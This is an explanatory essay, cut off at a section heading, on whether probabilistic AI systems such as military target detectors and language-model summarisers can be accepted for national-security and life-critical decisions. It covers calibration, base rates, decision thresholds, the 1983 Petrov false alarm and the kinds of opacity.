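# When Probabilistic AI Can Be Accepted for National Security and Life-Critical Decisions

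## Probabilistic systems and the decisions they enter

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which developers fit a mathematical function to examples instead of writing the rules a program should follow. It underlies software that finds vehicles in drone video, drafts intelligence summaries, guides some missiles and helps doctors read scans. These systems are all probabilistic, which means their outputs are estimates learned from data, and any single output may be wrong even when the system works as intended.

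Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use probabilistic AI systems in work where an error can kill people or start a conflict. These systems often perform very well on average, but often nobody can explain why they gave a particular answer, including a wrong one. Whoever permits or forbids their use must decide how much weight to give the average performance. Aviation, medicine and road transport face a similar difficulty.

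### Written rules and fitted functions

Symbolic AI, an older kind of AI, works from facts and rules that people write down. The program combines them by formal logic, so anyone who doubts an answer can trace it back to the rules that produced it. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives two examples of its success: the software that planned US logistics in the 1991 Gulf War, and the route-finding in today's navigation devices. The approach fails when nobody can state the rules. For example, no one has managed to write rules that identify a tank in a photograph from the brightness of the pixels.

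Machine learning treats a task as a function, f(x) = y. For an image, x is the list of pixel values, and y might be 1 for "vehicle present" and 0 for "no vehicle". An engineer chooses a flexible template for f, today usually a neural network, with a large number of adjustable values called parameters. A training algorithm compares the template's output with the correct y, which people have supplied for each example, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. In a classification task, the trained function is f(x) = p(y|x), the probability of each answer given the input, and the system returns the most likely answer. Developers normally freeze the parameters after training, so a model in the field does not learn from its mistakes until they retrain it.

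Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a toy case in which the truth is the curve y = x². A rule-based program that contains the equation gets every value right. A learned model is trained to fit a curve to only eleven data points, some of them slightly off because of measurement error. Where the points lie close together, the fitted curve follows the true one well. In a wide gap between points, no data constrain the curve, and a very flexible function such as a deep neural network could swing wildly. The model still returns values in the gap, in the same format as its accurate ones.

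Engineers cannot predict from theory how accurate a model will be, so they measure its accuracy on a test set, which consists of examples held back from training. The measured accuracy holds for new inputs only if they resemble the earlier examples. A difference between the data used to develop and test a system and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. Even a small shift can degrade performance. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the main US scientific advisory body, describes racing drones that learned to fly by trial and error. One beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but after a small change to the track, human champions beat the drones easily.

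Engineers ordinarily test a component against a written specification of what it must do. The National Academies point out that for a learned component, the set of training examples is the specification. A situation missing from the examples is therefore also missing from the specification, and a reviewer has no separate document that would reveal the omission.

### From photographs to a flagged vehicle

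Military image detectors are often trained first on civilian pictures. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) compared eight families of detector, most of which were trained on a public collection of 328,000 images. People had marked 2.5 million objects in those images and sorted them into 91 classes such as car, person, apple and clock. Developers can then fine-tune a detector by continuing its training on a smaller, more relevant set of images. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses such a set, made up of photographs of 18 types of military vehicle, from the T-72 and Leopard 2 tanks to the BTR-80 personnel carrier. Such pictures are scarcer on the internet than pictures of dogs, and their backgrounds vary less.

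The detector takes in each video frame as pixel values and returns rectangles, each with a class label (such as "vehicle") and a confidence score, which estimates how likely the label is to be right. The software drops rectangles that score below a cutoff and displays the rest. In Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform, each one appears as a yellow box on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A human validates the label. With a few clicks on the same screen, the user can then select the object as a target, compare the available means of striking it by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike.

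The first link in that chain works much better in some settings than in others. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's first detector, for video from ScanEagle drones, reached about 80% accuracy a week into its combat trials. That was in the project's first year, so the figure is weak evidence about later detectors. In a more recent and better documented test, Liezenga and colleagues ran detectors on 3,316 frames from military sites in France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way. They kept the footage private so that no model could have trained on it. The best detector approached 30% average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more of the objects, makes fewer false detections and places its boxes more accurately. The test merged all vehicles into one class, so the detectors did not have to tell a tank from a van. Fine-tuning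 on drone footage of Chinese cities improved detection from the air but worsened it from the ground. These were off-the-shelf models without military training data, so the result does not measure what a well-supplied army can field, but it supports the conclusion of Liezenga and colleagues that training on data from the actual domain is still necessary.

Even military data covers only the places and conditions where somebody collected it. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) explains that detectors of vehicles in aerial images lose accuracy when they move from one region to another, because road layouts, vehicle types, light and camera angles differ. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) attributes part of the problem to visual shortcuts, which are features that accompany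 the right answer in the training pictures but not elsewhere. For instance, a detector trained on pictures of tanks in mud might rely on the mud and miss tanks on tarmac. That paper uses camouflaged vehicles as its test case, where an opponent causes the distribution shift on purpose.

One remedy is a second mechanism that raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) treats this as part of demonstrating that an autonomous system is safe. The National Academies also want such an alarm, but caution that it works only if the training data already varies in all the important ways that new inputs will, which nobody can check before deployment.

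### From a question to an intelligence summary

A language model learns from text in a similar way. The training algorithm presents the beginning of a passage, compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the parameters. After training on enough text, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. To answer a question, it computes probabilities for the next word, adds a likely one to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until the answer is complete.

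Suppose an analyst asks Maven which armoured vehicles moved near a certain bridge overnight. The platform can give a language model documents that the analyst has uploaded and, CSIS reports, thousands of detections from the image detectors. The model generates a paragraph from this material word by word, perhaps with suggested courses of action. No step in the basic procedure checks whether a sentence is true. If one of the detections was false, it may well appear in the summary as fact, without the yellow box or the score that would have led the analyst to check it.

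Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Stop Saying "AI"* when they dispute a claim by Intrafind, a German company that sells a chatbot to the German armed forces. Intrafind says the chatbot cannot fabricate because it works from the organisation's own validated documents. Wood and colleagues call this almost certainly false, because good documents make good answers more likely but the output is still the most plausible continuation of the text. They are less critical of GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool that uses a language model mainly to find policy documents and much less to write text. Their argument establishes that fabrication remains possible, but its frequency has to be measured, because a rate of one summary in ten would call for different precautions from one in ten thousand.

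### Why the errors look strange

People make mistakes too, but Stadelmann and colleagues argue that these systems make different kinds of mistakes. One of their examples is a riddle given to a language model. A surgeon, who is the boy's father, says that he cannot operate because the boy is his son. Who is the surgeon to the boy? The question states that the surgeon is the boy's father, but the model replied that the surgeon was his mother and explained that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are male. Many versions of the riddle on the internet do have that answer, and their statistical influence on the model outweighed the wording of the question.

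They apply the same reasoning to a system that ranks possible targets by their similarity to sites of hostile activity in earlier conflicts. The system gives a high score to a place whose traffic matches the pattern. But since the data was collected, civilians have begun to move supplies in the same way, which an officer who knows the area would see at once. Another of their cases is software that flags departures from normal behaviour. It can miss a slow change in an enemy's movements because no single day looks odd, while an experienced analyst grows uneasy.

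These military cases are hypothetical, and a single riddle cannot establish an error rate. The argument is still persuasive because a system that relies on resemblance to past data should be expected to fail where that resemblance is misleading. Human supervisors may find these failures hard to anticipate. People have a fair sense of which cases a colleague will find hard, but that sense may be a poor guide to a model, which can handle a blurred image correctly and then fail on one that looks easy.

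### Four roles

The appeal of AI is clearest in sorting intelligence, because sensors collect far more data than people can review. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data. Clearview AI matches faces against a collection that it says contains 10 billion images. Primer's software picks out speech in intercepted radio traffic, then translates and summarises it.

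Other systems propose targets. Lavender, an Israeli system known mainly through journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts, gives people a risk score based on their phone contacts, social-media connections and changes of address, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Gospel, another Israeli system, does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Systems that sort intelligence or propose targets count as decision support systems because a human decides what to do with the output.

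In an autonomous weapon system, software selects and engages targets without further human intervention once somebody activates the system. Simple versions have existed for decades. A newer example is the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile, whose image-recognition algorithm can lock on to a target without the operator in an emergency. The algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, and they doubt that this is enough. Whether it is enough also depends on the variety of the frames, since carefully chosen stills vary far more than continuous film of the same few vehicles.

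The remaining role is life-critical civil work. The National Academies find that deep neural networks are used in medical imaging, self-driving vehicles, traffic control and avionics, where a missed tumour or an undetected pedestrian can mean a death. Collision avoidance and diagnosis have at least one advantage over targeting, because the systems seldom face an opponent trying to mislead them.

Wood and colleagues survey this variety to show that a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another. Ethnic bias is a serious worry with face recognition but hardly arises in the same form with Primer's audio software, which could instead mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. A system that proposes targets may tempt people to let it decide who is to die. When an operator has already narrowed down the target and a missile homes in on it by itself, the worry is mostly whether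 the missile will hit the right thing.

Wood and colleagues' point holds for criticisms of how a system is used, but criticisms of the statistical method itself, such as those of Stadelmann and colleagues, apply wherever developers use the method. Wood and colleagues themselves note that an intelligence system and a targeting system can make exactly the same mistake and differ only in the consequences. One system can also fill several roles. Maven sorts images, proposes targets and transmits the order to strike, so readers cannot tell from the software's label which concerns apply to it.

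### Accepting a system and relying on an output

Acceptance and reliance are separate decisions, though arguments about whether people "should trust AI" tend to merge them. Acceptance is a responsible authority's decision to allow a system for a stated purpose. Reliance is a user's decision to follow or set aside a single output. Trust is the user's expectation that the system will perform well, and it is distinct from both decisions. For example, a user who is short of time may follow a system without trusting it much.

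The authority considers all the cases a system will handle. According to the National Academies, safety engineers list the harms a system could cause, estimate how severe and how frequent each would be, and add safeguards until the risk falls below a tolerable level. They present the evidence in a "safety case" for a defined environment. The tolerable level depends on the system's purpose, so an aircraft in military service may carry more risk than the same aircraft with paying passengers. A system may also be accepted even if one of its components is imperfect. The National Academies report that the best image classifier is 97% accurate on a standard test, and that safety-critical systems are usually allowed only one error in a billion. Engineers try to close that gap with safeguards outside the model, such as radar that still works when camera recognition fails.

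Stadelmann and colleagues write that a model good enough for acceptance probably works very well on average and for typical inputs, yet any given result might be wrong. An analyst looking at a yellow box wants to know whether that particular box is correct, given the light and the nearby treeline. The analyst may have good reason to reject an output from a system that the authority was right to accept. Conversely, one correct output may be luck, and does not show that the authority was right to accept the system.

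How much of the justification each of the two decisions must provide depends on the system's role. Nobody reviews individual outputs of an emergency braking system, or of an autonomous weapon after launch, so the whole justification has to come earlier, from the decisions to accept the system and to switch it on. That justification holds only under the system's operating conditions, meaning the places, inputs, opponents and tasks that testing and approval covered. Decision support allows a second judgment, but the authority may accept the system because an analyst will check its outputs, while the analyst goes along with the outputs because the authority has accepted the system, so that no one judges the case at hand.

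### Three questions

Whether a probabilistic system is acceptable for national security and life-critical decisions depends on three questions. The first is whether people lose only an explanation when a system is opaque, or also the ability to foresee its failures. A system is opaque when the people concerned cannot tell how or why it reached its output. A neural network's parameters do not read as rules, so people mostly cannot trace its outputs back as they can with a symbolic program.

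The standard of justification for a use that can kill might require only that the system have a good record, or it might also require the person who authorises an attack to have reasons that bear on the particular target.

Even a system with a middling record may be usable under supervision if its operators can tell good outputs from bad ones when a decision depends on them. Otherwise, their review removes few errors, and the people affected by the decisions face an error rate close to the system's own.

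## Confidence, base rates and the threshold for acting

An operator judging an output usually looks first at its confidence score. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile* describes a hypothetical soldier whose drone finds three men a kilometre ahead of his platoon. His software computes a 59% chance that they are hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. It offers him the options of investigating further, passing the track to a remotely piloted aircraft, or coordinating a strike. Whether 59% is enough for any of these depends on how accurate the estimate is and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

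### What a score of 59% means

The article interprets the 59% score to mean that the group would be hostile 59 times out of 100. That is correct only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 59% of all the groups the software scores at 59% are hostile. A single case cannot confirm or refute the number, because these three men either are hostile or are not. Testers therefore need many cases in which they know the truth.

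The usual test of calibration sorts outputs into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of outputs that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap across the bins, weighted by the number of outputs in each. Suppose a detector gives 800 boxes a score of 60%, and 480 are right. It gives another 200 boxes a score of 90%, and 150 are right. The gap is zero in the first bin and 15 points in the second. The expected calibration error is therefore only 3 points, even though the scores an operator is most likely to act on are 15 points too high.

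The result also depends on how many bins the tester chooses. For this reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the true probability.

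Accuracy and calibration are different properties. A detector that is right 70% of the time and always gives a score of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find its mistakes. If another detector is right 95% of the time but always gives 99.9%, it is much more accurate but badly overconfident. Engineers can change calibration without changing accuracy. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's raw outputs by a single number, chosen using examples held back from training, before converting them to probabilities. This raises or lowers the model's confidence without changing its top answer.

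*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called LifeEval, in which language models were given a person's sex and minimum age. They were asked to guess the age of death and give the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. Based on the true probabilities from US life tables, the highest achievable average score was 56.8%. OpenAI's o3 scored 54.2% with an average confidence of 54.1%. Claude Haiku 3, an older model from Anthropic, scored almost as well at 53.0%, but its average confidence was 79.8%.

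### Ten thousand vehicles

How often a detector's flags are right depends on both its error rates and the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything the system examines.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 100 of them are hostile. A detector flags 95% of the hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which gives 95 true flags and 495 false ones. Only about 16% of the 590 flagged vehicles are hostile, even though the detector classifies 95% of all vehicles correctly. A device that never flagged anything would classify 99% of them correctly.

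By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a flagged vehicle is hostile is d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)), where b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The table applies this formula to the same detector in traffic with different base rates.

| Hostile vehicles among 10,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
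| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

The first row resembles a test set in which developers have collected equal numbers of hostile and harmless vehicles. On that set, a score of 95% for every flagged vehicle would be calibrated. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is hostile, the system would still give each flagged vehicle a score of 95%, but only 16% of the flags would be correct. A changed base rate is thus a distribution shift that no operator could notice from any single picture, since each vehicle looks the same as it did in the test.

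A flag is still useful because it raises the probability that a vehicle is hostile from 1% to 16%, and only 5 hostile vehicles remain among the 9,410 that the detector did not flag. If a second sensor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 true flags and only about 25 of the 495 false ones, so roughly 78% of the confirmed flags will be right. If the second sensor makes the same mistakes as the first, perhaps because both misclassify the same decoys, checking with it adds almost no information.

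### The missile warning of September 1983

Missile warning is an extreme case because real attacks are so rare. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences that duty officers held to evaluate possible threats to North America. The officers held 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, and none of the detections was an attack. Four incidents in those two years led to a conference at the next level. In one, somebody accidentally fed simulated data into the live computer. In another, a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s in a message that gave the number of incoming missiles.

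The network combined satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor with radars that track the missile itself, so that staff could check one type of sensor against the other. During the chip failure, staff noticed within minutes that the sensors showed no missiles and that the command posts were receiving different numbers.

The best-known false alarm of the period occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning satellite system, Oko, indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest" after the signal had passed 28 or 29 checks. He reported a malfunction, though he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that he had been far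 from certain.

Invented numbers can illustrate how such a strong alert could leave so much doubt. Suppose that Oko would detect a real attack 99% of the time and would produce a convincing false alarm on one night in 1,000. Suppose also that the prior, meaning the probability of an attack before anyone considers the alarm, is 1 in 100,000 on any given night. Ten million nights would then contain 100 attacks and 99 true alarms, but also about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would be real about 1% of the time. If political tension had raised the prior to 1 in 1,000, an alarm would be real about 50% of the time, which happens to match Petrov's own estimate. The probability that an alarm is real therefore depends heavily on the prior, which nobody knows.

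Petrov's reasons fit into this calculation. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) lists three. First, a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, which concerns the prior. Second, the system had entered service only nine months before and operators knew that false alarms happened, which concerns the false-alarm rate. Third, a real attack would not consist of a handful of missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing so few would then reduce even odds of a real attack to about 1 in 50. Petrov also told his interviewer that ground radar, which he considered more reliable than the satellites, had not confirmed a launch. But radar would have detected missiles only some time after a launch, so the lack of confirmation in the first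 minutes was weak evidence against an attack.

Petrov's decision may not have prevented a nuclear strike, although popular accounts, including an Arab News article of September 2026, say it did. Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm had apparently travelled up the chain automatically, and he thinks senior officers would probably have recognised it as false in any case. The most they could have done was issue a preliminary command, which allows a launch order to be transmitted but does not order a launch. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, also said the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation. Their view is uncertain too, because the Soviet record consists mostly of memoirs and interviews, but it fits Podvig's description of Soviet launch procedures.

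### The threshold for acting

A probability becomes a decision only when somebody compares the costs of the possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a target is hostile. C_FP is the cost of a false positive, here a strike on something harmless, and C_FN is the cost of a false negative, here holding fire against something hostile. A strike is a mistake only if the target is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Holding fire is a mistake only if the target is hostile, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Striking has the lower expected cost when

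(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly striking is 9 times worse than wrongly holding fire, the threshold is 90%, and if it is 99 times worse, the threshold is 99%. The soldier's 59% passes only the 50% threshold, and the flagged vehicle's 16% passes none of them.

Other actions have lower thresholds. A closer look at harmless men wastes a few minutes of the drone's time. If missing a hostile group is 9 times worse than that, the threshold for looking is 10%, so a 16% chance that the group is hostile is enough. In Petrov's case, a 50% chance of attack would be far too low for launching missiles, but it might be high enough for warning his superiors that an attack was possible. By his own account, he told them that the system was wrong, although he was less certain of this than he told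 them.

Overconfidence is more harmful when the threshold for acting is high. Suppose a system gives 100 targets a score of 99%, and wrongly striking is 99 times worse than wrongly holding fire, which sets the threshold for striking at 99%. If the score is inflated and only 90 of the targets are hostile, striking them all causes 10 × 99 = 990 units of harm, while holding fire causes 90. An army that correctly applied the threshold to the inflated score would do eleven times as much harm as one that ignored the system and never fired.

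Many people will object that these harms cannot be measured on one scale. A wrong strike kills civilians, while holding fire may harm soldiers or other civilians, or worsen the outcome of a battle. There is no agreed way to weigh these losses against each other, and they often fall on different people. On some moral views, no benefit elsewhere can offset the wrong of killing an innocent person, so there is no correct value for C_FP.

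One reply is that every cutoff implies a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, whether or not anybody states it. An army that struck all 590 flagged vehicles in the earlier example would accept 495 wrong strikes for 95 right ones, as if wrongly holding fire were more than five times worse than wrongly striking. Few commanders would defend that ratio aloud. This is a good reason to state the ratio openly, but it does not answer the moral objection, because the ratio implied by a policy describes the policy and cannot justify it.

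But if the objector treats the harm of a wrong strike as infinite, the threshold rises to 100% and rules out every strike, including those that humans decide on without AI. A less absolute position has to take its standard of certainty from somewhere else, such as the law of armed conflict. The formula is still useful when the decision doesn't depend on the exact ratio. Two commanders who set the ratio at 9 and 99 would disagree about striking a target that is 95% likely to be valid, but both should hold fire at 59%.

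### How errors accumulate

A decision may depend on many outputs, but a score usually describes only one. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a visual inspection model that is right about 95% of individual images. The software divides a large item into as many as 30 image patches and classifies each separately. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.95^30, or 21.5%, so the chance of at least one error is 78.5%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the model would have to be right on about 99.83% of patches.

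The calculation assumes that errors on different patches are independent. In practice they may cluster, for instance when glare spoils several patches of the same item. Fewer items would then contain an error, but each of those items would contain more errors. The 78.5% is therefore best treated as a warning about how quickly small error rates add up across patches, and engineers still have to measure the error rate for whole items.

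Errors accumulate over time in the same way. At the invented rate of one convincing false alarm per 1,000 nights, a missile warning system would have about a 97% chance of producing at least one within ten years. Errors also accumulate across processing steps. If software must detect a vehicle, identify its type, match it to a unit and summarise the result, and each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds about 81% of the time, but the analyst may see a score from only the last step.

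### Declining to answer, and answering with a set

A system can reduce its errors by abstaining, which means passing a case to a person or another sensor when its confidence score is too low. Developers choose the cutoff using examples held back from training, raising it until the error rate among the cases the system still answers is acceptable. A higher cutoff leaves fewer wrong answers but sends more cases to people who may have little time for them.

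The rule of choosing the action with the least expected harm extends to this third option. Suppose again that wrongly striking does 9 units of harm and wrongly holding fire does 1, and that a second look does 0.3 units through delay and always settles the question. Striking at once then has the least expected harm only when confidence is above about 97%, and holding fire without a second look only when it is below 30%. Between those thresholds the soldier should take the second look, even at 92%, where the two-option rule would have allowed a strike. This range shrinks when delay does more harm.

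Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and the developer decides in advance how often the set must contain the right one. Suppose the target is 90% and the developer has 99 labelled images that were not used in training. For each image, the developer calculates an error score for the correct label, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to it, then sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. For a new image, the software calculates the same score for every possible label and keeps those with scores at or below the cutoff. A clear image may produce the set "tank", and a murky one "tank, tractor or lorry".

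If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set includes the correct label. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be larger.

The 90% is an average over all images, so the rate for a rare class can be much lower. On the road with 100 hostile vehicles among 10,000, a method that always returned the set "harmless" would include the right answer 99% of the time and miss every hostile vehicle. Developers can calculate a separate cutoff for each class, but this requires enough verified examples of hostile vehicles, which they may not have.

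Distribution shift voids the guarantees of both methods, because both depend on new cases resembling the held-back examples. An abstention cutoff that kept errors to 2% in one region may allow 20% in another. In conformal prediction, the new image is no longer equally likely to take any place in the list. A model can also give a high score to an input that is far from its training data. A new pattern of camouflage could lead a detector to classify a tank as a lorry with 98% confidence, and then it would neither abstain nor include "tank" in the set. Stadelmann and colleagues note that many commercial systems lack methods for quantifying uncertainty.

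Oko's false alarm illustrates the same danger, although the system was not a learned one, so far as the published accounts show. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up in a way that maximised the sunlight reflected from high clouds. The system gave the alert its highest reliability rating, even though this may have been the first such alignment since it entered service.

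### Language models' stated confidence

A language model will give a confidence figure when asked. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this figure is itself only generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. Recent measurements support a milder claim, that the figures are informative but often too high.

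In their preregistered study of 11 models, Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. The gap varied with difficulty, so subtracting nine points from every figure would not correct it. On the hardest LifeEval questions, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability of being right was 9.6%. On easy science and reading questions, most models were underconfident. People show the same pattern. This is a problem for intelligence work because analysts are most likely to want help with hard questions, where the models were overconfident. Models that work through a problem step by step before answering had an expected calibration error of 3.7 points on LifeEval, compared with 15 for ordinary chat models. The study used models such as o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, so its exact figures may not hold for later models.

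ConfidenceBench tests 15 somewhat newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which were deliberately written so that only someone who had been at a particular place could answer them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, though one person is a weak baseline. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The tied scores are weak evidence for that, and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so LifeEval separates accuracy from calibration more convincingly.

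Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Not all five were necessarily miscalibrated, because a perfectly calibrated system that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25. That is the worst expected score a perfectly calibrated system can have, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 indicates serious miscalibration. It nearly always stated a confidence either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. It was also one of the newest Google models in the test, which suggests that buyers cannot assume a newer model is better calibrated.

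The confidence that small models state can be even less useful. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence scores more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers were right. Models of this size can run on a laptop, which would suit a unit with no reliable connection to a data centre, but their confidence scores would hardly help the unit decide which answers to check.

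*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate* points out that a model trained to continue text does not decline to continue by default. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite results from an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench, showing that training a model to reason step by step can make it less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. A model trained this way may therefore give better probabilities on answerable questions and still fail to abstain on unanswerable ones.

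Models can contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence suggests. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy in the models' internal activations, the intermediate numbers they compute while producing an answer. The stated confidence depended on a nearly separate signal. The researchers reduced calibration error by reading the internal estimate and steering the stated figure towards it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to state a confidence derived from its own repeated attempts at a question. This improved calibration across 16 standard academic benchmarks. However, *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate* cites evidence that models' self-assessment degrades under distribution shift,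 when inputs differ from the training data. An intelligence agency would therefore have to measure calibration again on its own questions, using cases where it later learned the answer.

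## What opacity is and what it prevents people from knowing

An operator can use a well-calibrated confidence score to learn how often similar outputs are right, but not why the system produced this one. People call a system opaque, or a "black box", when nobody can explain its outputs. They use these terms for several problems, which affect different people and have different remedies.

### Four kinds of opacity

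Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), caused by secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and complexity that even a system's builders cannot understand.

In secrecy, somebody has the information but withholds it. For example, a ministry may classify it, or a company may treat it as a trade secret. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, describe firms that keep their methods closed for fear of losing a competitive advantage, although the armed forces buying the product need to know how it works. They suggest that suppliers could keep a system closed to the general market but let trusted government partners audit it under contract. Some secrecy has a good military reason, since an enemy who learned which visual features a detector relies on could hide them, but this doesn't justify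 keeping the information from the commander who uses the detector.

Even when information is available, the person who needs it may lack the expertise to interpret it. An officer may have the complete test report and still not know what an average precision of 30% means for tonight's patrol. Training or a technical adviser can solve much of this problem.

Complexity prevents even experts with full access from understanding why a neural network produced a given output. The engineers who built the network can print every parameter and, in principle, check every multiplication it performs on one image, but no step in that very long calculation corresponds to a reason such as "it has a turret".

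The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Humphreys was writing about simulations whose calculations are too fast and complex for any group of humans to follow. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a philosophical essay, treats Burrell's third kind of opacity as a variant of Humphreys's notion.

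On this definition, a targeting system may be opaque to its operator and much less so to its supplier. But Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from a person's limits. If he is right, better training for officers would not reduce that opacity.

Opacity of provenance, which Burrell's list does not cover, occurs when a reader cannot see which data or tool a statement in a report came from. It can occur even when every tool involved is simple. For example, one summary may mention a hostile vehicle near a bridge and another may mention armour gathering at the river, when both statements come from the same detection. An analyst who cannot trace them may take the second as confirmation from an independent sensor, although it adds no evidence.

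An output is harder to trace to its sources when AI systems are linked. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), the retired British military lawyer William Boothby asks whether combining many AI systems' results into one output makes it impossible to explain. Developers can at least record where each sentence of the output came from by attaching the image, score and software version behind it.

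### What each person loses

The table sets the four kinds of opacity against the tasks of four people.

| Kind of opacity | Commander, foreseeing failures | Engineer, diagnosing them | Operator, checking one output | Investigator, reviewing a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Does not see where tests went badly | Can repair the system only if the supplier employs or admits them | Does not know what the system looks for | May not obtain the records or the software |
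| Lack of expertise | Misreads the test report | Loses little | Misreads the score | Depends on a technical adviser |
| Complexity | Gets little warning of failures in untested conditions | Cannot locate the cause in the parameters | Has no reasons to compare with the picture | Can establish what the system did but often not why |
| Provenance | Does not know which tool's limits apply | Cannot tell which component failed | May count one detection twice | Cannot reconstruct what the approving officer relied on |

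Investigators have the most to find out. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) note in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of work by the UN's disarmament research institute, that a review after an attack has to establish why the system behaved as it did and why its use had certain effects. It also has to judge whether the people responsible reasonably anticipated those effects and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm. Boothby argues that investigators can identify and understand a person's mistake, but may be unable to find out what went wrong with an AI system in time, or at all.

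This comparison is somewhat generous to humans, because a soldier's account of a split-second decision may be mistaken or self-serving. Investigators can also rerun a model's decision, which they cannot do with a soldier's, if the army has kept the input and the exact version of the software. They can then edit the treeline out of the image, or change the light, and see whether the output changes. This will not fully explain the decision, but it can identify what made the difference in that case. If the army has deleted the video or replaced the software without keeping a copy, investigators cannot run these tests, however simple the model was.

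### Understanding and predictability

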